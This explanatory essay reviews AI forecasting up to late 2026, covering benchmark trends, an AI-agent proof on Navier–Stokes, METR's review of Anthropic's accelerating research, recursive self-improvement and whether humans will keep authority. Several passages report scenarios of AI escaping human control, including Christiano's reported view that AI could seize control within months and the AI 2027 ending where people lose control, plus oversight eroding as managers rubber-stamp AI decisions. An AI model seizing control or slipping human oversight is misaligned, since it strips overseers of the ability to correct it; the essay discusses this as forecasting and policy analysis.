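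Part of the problem was arithmetic. Todd admits to having read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. They usually start slowly, speed up in the middle and slow down near 100%, and on such a curve a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. The log-odds used earlier make this easier to see. Suppose a model starts at 2% and its log-odds increase by 1 every six months. Its scores will be

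2%, 5%, 13%, 29%, 53%, 75%

A forecaster who sees only the first two scores and adds 3 points every six months will predict a final score of 17% instead of 75%.

Todd also misjudged the trend. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the faster trend and the older one. The faster trend continued, and anyone who didn't expect it to would have been too low on most rows of the table, so the five failures are not independent.

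Todd has a stake in the result, both as a forecaster and as the writer of a March 2025 article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. A finding that nearly everyone was too cautious makes that article look better. Todd does report embarrassing results, including a forecast that leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, which looks too high. But Todd chose what to score, and two of the five measures are checkable maths and programming problems, where AI has improved fastest. Optimists might do less well in a review of forecasts about research plans or monthly accounts, but hardly anyone made forecasts about those precise enough to score.

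Forecasters have since come to expect more from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters had been slower to expect much from AI, but by then they expected the eight-hour tasks and AGI earlier than the experts did.

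### The mathematics of 2026

The largest error in any of these surveys was about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize problems. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing problem such as one of these in 27 years, or about 2050. Todd reports that the median forecast had moved to about 2054 by December 2024.

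AI solved one of the prize problems 21 months later. The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For more than 90 years, nobody knew whether the speed of a smooth flow could become infinite at some point. 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on the unsolved prize problems in early September 2026. The agents could message one another, run code and search a stored copy of the internet.

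About 100 of the agents were working on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. After some 50 hours they solved a version of that problem with no outside force. OpenAI then moved the agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, they proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can develop a point of infinite speed in a finite time. The model GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

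Around 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost at roughly $10 million. That would pay a mathematician on $200,000 a year for 50 years, so it isn't obvious that the machines were cheaper than people, as the definition of high-level machine intelligence requires. But people had been trying to solve the problem for 90 years. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. By mid-November it had also solved half of a second prize problem.

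Some forecasters had been much closer than the AI researchers. In a 2025 round of the expert panel, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

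Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The gap was small in mathematics, perhaps because a computer can check a new proof as reliably as an old one. People still made several of the important decisions about Navier–Stokes. They chose the problems, noticed that the Euler result was promising, and moved the agents. The 2016 survey's hardest mathematical task included choosing which theorems to prove, and this proof does not show that AI can do that well.

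High-level machine intelligence by definition requires machines to be better than people at every task, so its date depends on the slowest task. Researchers were too optimistic about laundry and LEGO, so the error also doesn't mean that the predicted dates for high-level machine intelligence are 28 years too late. There is no comparable record for judgment tasks, because the surveys asked about very few of them.

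### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known public predictions mostly erred in the other direction, by expecting progress too soon. By September 2026 the AI Forecast Ledger had logged 11 and settled five, of which four had missed their dates. One of the four was Hinton's forecast about radiologists. In the others, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fifth prediction, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students by 2025, was correct. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 that year, enough for gold.

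The website logs the loudest predictions it can find, and people who want attention have a reason to name an early date. Five cases are also too few to show how often AI company leaders are wrong. Todd thinks these leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that anyone who assumed that what they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

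The successful prediction was about a contest with an answer key. Hinton and Altman predicted what employers would do, which depends on adoption as well as capability. Most forecasters were more careful about adoption and correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

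## The disagreement in late 2026 over independent complex decisions

Few people who followed AI in late 2026 disputed that it could prove theorems or write most of a company's code. But they disagreed about whether it would ever make decisions such as how to run that company, and their estimates of when differed by decades.

Some expect AI to become extremely good at work that people can specify and check, while people go on deciding what to do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two long-standing critics of language models, expect something similar from today's methods, but their reason is that they think the models lack an ability needed to make good decisions.

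Others expect AI to reach professional level on most non-physical work around the middle of the century. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel said 2050, but the answers varied widely, and a quarter of the panel said 2039 or earlier.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts the fastest progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slowed its development. White-collar work includes the decisions of managers, lawyers and investors.

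These people disagree about four easily confused questions: whether AI's skill at work that can be checked carries over to judgment, how reliable AI will become, how much anyone can predict, and whether people will hand authority to AI.

### The argument for a fast path

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine better than people at all such work could therefore design an even better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. People now call this process recursive self-improvement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. The question is fair, since people at AI companies still buy the chips and decide which model to train next.

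In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story based on Good's argument. In it, a fictional American company uses its models for AI research. The models take over all the programming early in 2027, and by the end of the year the company has superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. In one of the story's two endings, the company races ahead and people lose control. In the other, it slows down to make its systems safer.

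The argument needs all of these to be true:

1. AI already makes AI research considerably faster.
2. Each improvement brings the next one sooner, even as the easy ideas run out.
3. This continues until AI can do the whole of AI research without people.
4. AI that can do this can soon do other professional work as well.
5. Nobody deliberately slows the process down.

A conclusion that depends on several likely steps can still be unlikely. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. Lifland and colleagues leave out the last step by assuming no slowdown, and the chance of the remaining four would be about 41%.

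### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence for the first step comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, reading internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

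The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

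METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Attributing 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

and Lifland and colleagues use 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably helped in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

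Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, so an account of rapid progress could have been worth a lot to it. But the company's public statements were more modest than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

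Anthropic may also have had a reason to stay below two, because its safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as twice the fastest earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already passed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

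METR's finding is fairly good evidence that AI speeds up progress on tasks with clear answers, particularly since some people had expected a smaller effect. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The finding is not evidence that AI can do the research alone. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life".

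### From twice as fast to a superhuman researcher

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose better methods normally account for 60% of progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, methods must improve *s* times as fast as before:

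0.4 + 0.6*s* = 2, so *s* ≈ 2.7

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of new methods is proportional to the square root of their product. For the pace to rise 2.7 times with no extra experiments, labour must rise by a factor of 2.7², or about 7. Cotra's range is 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the current figure may be about 10.

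Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to fit. But people can misjudge this badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at estimating how much time they save.

Whether progress then explodes depends on whether better AI speeds up research by more than the shortage of easy ideas slows it down. Suppose AI takes six months to double in ability. If each further doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings take

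6 × (1 − 0.8^10) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 27 months

If each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, ten doublings take about 13 years. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the details of bottlenecks, among other things.

Lifland and colleagues estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

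| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their own model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree partly because most of them use data from the same company. The earliest date is also the most doubtful. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. To allow for METR's report, the group kept only the simulated futures where this happened. These were the most extreme futures, so they naturally lead to an early date. The dates became later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. When something happens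 that had such a low probability under a model, the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

The group's forecasts have moved a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their story, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November all of them considered 2027 likely, mainly because of METR's report. They were right to respond to new evidence, but their forecasts moved forward by a year in three months and could move back again.

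Others who take the fast path seriously are less sure of the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could seize control from people within 6 to 12 months. Such a seizure would be the most extreme kind of independent decision, since nobody would have delegated it.

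### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs in them. They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons. They also expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that they did not use "normal" to suggest that the effects would be small or easy to predict.

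They also think that the outside world limits how fast AI itself can improve. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which have to fail in real conditions before engineers can fix them. Collecting those failures takes time, and many people would rather not be the test subjects. Driving supports this argument, since Google's project started in 2009 and Waymo was still finding new kinds of road closure in 2026. The argument is weaker for AI research, where a company can run its experiments on its own computers.

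In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research Claude was doing. Benjamin Todd extended the lines and projected that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Narayanan looked at the same chart and saw no sign of an intelligence explosion. Many software teams already had AI write almost all their code, yet they released new versions only moderately faster, and it was unclear whether users were better off. Narayanan expects the same in research, with AI doing whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people doing the work in between, which is hard to define but still essential.

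METR's assessment, published after Narayanan wrote this, is the best evidence against his view. If people were still the bottleneck, automating more tasks should not have doubled the pace of progress. But METR measured progress by benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, where Narayanan would expect AI to help most, and a user might not notice the difference.

### A prediction about predictions

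*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the testable prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

Critics soon predicted otherwise. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AI would clearly beat most trained people working without AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* listed the claims about forecasting and persuasion among those that the evidence had refuted or would soon refute.

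As of December 2026, the prediction has narrowly survived. The summer's tie on Metaculus is not meaningful outperformance, and the professionals did not work as a team with automated tools, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. But the bots had closed a wide gap in about a year. One bot came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, and an AI won the cup that September.

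The critics may also win their bet, because they named an easier opponent. Most trained people are worse forecasters than a team of selected professionals, so AI could beat most trained people without beating such a team.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the prediction because they thought chance limits all forecasters and that trained people are already close to the limit. The scores cannot settle this yet. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the Metaculus professionals' Brier score 0.13 better than that of someone who always answers 50%, which makes it about 0.12. In sport, prediction markets beat the 50% guess by only 0.04. If the true chance of one outcome were about 86% on every Metaculus question, even a perfect forecaster would score

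0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.12

and nobody could do better than the professionals. If the answers are mostly knowable in advance, there is still plenty of room for improvement. The next few seasons should help to show which is true. If chance is the limit, AI should stop improving at about the level of the professionals, but if it pulls clearly ahead, people were not near the limit.

A limit on prediction would not by itself keep people in charge. If neither a person nor a program can forecast next year's demand for plumbing with more than 60% accuracy, a plumber might still prefer the program because it is cheaper and can compare a hundred options. The limit is a reason to doubt that AI will make enormously better decisions than people, as in the fast path, but not that it will make equally good ones.

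### Is something missing?

LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that allows a person or animal to imagine the result of an action before taking it. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds AI with world models. One of LeCun's usual arguments compares amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly 2 million bytes a second:

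16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes

By age four, a child has taken in about as much data as all the text that companies use to train a large language model, and can clear a table, which the model cannot do. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text.

The argument is strong for robots, and the late arrival of laundry-folding machines supports it, but it is weaker for office decisions. People blind from birth lack that stream of visual data and still decide as well as anyone else. Most of what matters in deciding whether to buy a van, such as prices, orders and debts, is already in words and numbers.

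Marcus, a psychologist, argues that neural networks fail on cases unlike their training data and need to be combined with programs that follow explicit rules. Marcus was badly wrong about mathematics in 2025, but the systems that succeeded partly followed this advice by writing and running code and having a rule-following program check their proofs. Marcus may therefore have been right about the method and underestimated how soon it would produce results.

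In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the missing ability was learning on the job. A new employee becomes more useful over six months by noticing mistakes and picking up the firm's habits, whereas a language model starts every job with the same weights. One reply is that an agent can keep notes and reread them, but notes contain only what someone has put into words, which brings back Polanyi's problem. For example, it is easier for an agent to write down that a customer pays late than to describe the tone of voice that means the customer is in trouble.

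Patel had guessed that AI would not learn on the job as well as people do until about 2032. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. People who expect fast progress can also reply that if AI speeds up research, it will help to find whatever is missing. That argument holds only if AI can come up with new ideas as well as test existing ones.

### Judgment

Judgment is easier to practise in AI research than in most fields, because an idea for training a model often produces a better or worse score within days. The plumber can't find out that quickly whether buying a van was a good decision. AI could therefore become excellent at research while it is still mediocre at management.

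AI may not be an excellent researcher yet either. In the typical future that Lifland and colleagues kept in their model, AI in September 2026 already matched the median researcher in "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. But the best public models did poorly on Epoch AI's research tasks two months later, which gives reason to doubt this. Companies have stronger unreleased models, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says they run them with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public uses. But METR had data on some of these internal models and still reported no major independent contributions to the core of the work.

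The best argument for expecting success in AI research to spread to other decisions is that a superhuman researcher might invent a way to train AI with far fewer marked examples. Judgment tasks would then be much easier to learn. Nobody has published such a method yet.

### Reliability

In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), people from both camps expected AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, and to remain unsuitable where mistakes are unacceptable. This forecast applied only if a much stronger form of AI did not arrive first, and the AI Futures Project now thinks one probably will.

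Waymo's taxis are an exception to the pessimistic part of this forecast, because they crash less often than human drivers even though mistakes in driving can kill people. But they took more than a decade of work on one task in a few cities. Gathering the same evidence that an AI could run companies would take thousands of companies and a long time.

Unreliable AI can still be very useful in research. Suppose an AI proposes 100 changes to a training method, each costs $1,000 to test, and 90 turn out to be useless. The company gets ten improvements for $100,000. By contrast, a bookkeeping program that was wrong nine times out of ten would be worthless, and so would a manager who had to buy 100 vans to find the ten worth buying. AI could therefore speed up its own development long before it is reliable enough to decide on a loan, so slow progress in offices is only weak evidence against the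 fast path.

### Handing over authority

Even a dependable system makes independent decisions only if people let it. Narayanan wants people to remain a bottleneck so that they stay in control. They need not approve every task, as long as they can step in at enough points in the whole process. Narayanan also wants governments to regulate the closed loop, in which AI develops its successor without human involvement, rather than limit computing power.

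People have been inconsistent about handing over decisions that machines could make as well as they could. They let driverless taxis brake on their own because nobody could approve each use of the brakes in time, and because the companies, not the passengers, are responsible for crashes. Swedish clinics still had a radiologist read every mammogram. Kentucky's judges were given risk scores but gradually went back to making decisions as they had before.

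Supporters of the fast path reply that competition will weaken this caution. If one investment firm lets AI trade without approval and earns more, its rivals will find it expensive to keep requiring approval. This is plausible where results come quickly and the firm bears its own losses, but less so for judges and surgeons, who do not lose business to faster rivals in the same way.

Authority can also pass to AI without anyone deciding to hand it over. A manager who approves an AI's payment requests without reading them is still responsible for the payments but no longer chooses them. When the AI is usually right, reading each request seems a waste of time, so as the system improves, a signature may become weaker evidence that a human considered the decision. People who expect humans to stay in charge need to explain how those humans will stay attentive. Narayanan's answer is better tools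 for understanding and controlling AI, which depends on companies investing in them.

### What economists disagree about

Economists disagree more about what would happen after AI improves than about how fast it will improve, though most arguments about its future concentrate on speed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, writes prize-quality books and negotiates their publishing contracts.

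Each person gave the chance of each scenario and the economic growth they would expect in it. If *p* is the chance of a scenario and *g* is growth in that scenario, the overall forecast is

*p*(slow) × *g*(slow) + *p*(moderate) × *g*(moderate) + *p*(rapid) × *g*(rapid)

Two economists' growth forecasts can therefore differ because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, or about how much it would raise growth. Suppose both expect growth of 3.5% with rapid progress and 2% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%. Their forecasts are 2.15% and 2.75%. Now suppose both give it a 30% chance and still expect 2% otherwise, but one expects growth of 2.5% with rapid progress and the other 8%. Their forecasts are 2.15% and 3.8%. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what very capable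 AI would do to the economy.

On average, the economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Even with rapid progress, they expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults working or looking for work, down from 62% when they answered. AI would cause roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million lost jobs. These are large changes, but such an economy would still need people to make decisions.

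Economists may rely too much on history, since nobody has data on an economy in which machines outperform people at most tasks. Karger and colleagues cite a review of the arguments for "explosive" growth, meaning growth far above anything in recent history. The review put the odds of such growth by 2100 at roughly even if AI can broadly replace human labour. METR's report came out eight months after the survey. Seeing it might have changed the economists' estimates of how likely rapid progress is, but they would have learned little from it about the question that divided them most.

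### A choice about speed

The AI Futures Project forecasts how fast AI would develop if nobody deliberately held it back, but it recommends that governments and companies do hold it back, first through an industry-wide pause and then through an international agreement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes recursive self-improvement as possible soon but not inevitable.

Companies have begun to propose limits. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. More than 1,300 people at AI companies have asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace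 of AI development.

If such limits took hold, AI could remain at roughly its present level of independence for years, even if the technical argument for a fast path is right. Most of these proposals depend on agreement, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Amodei made the appeal while METR's staff were at Anthropic, finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.
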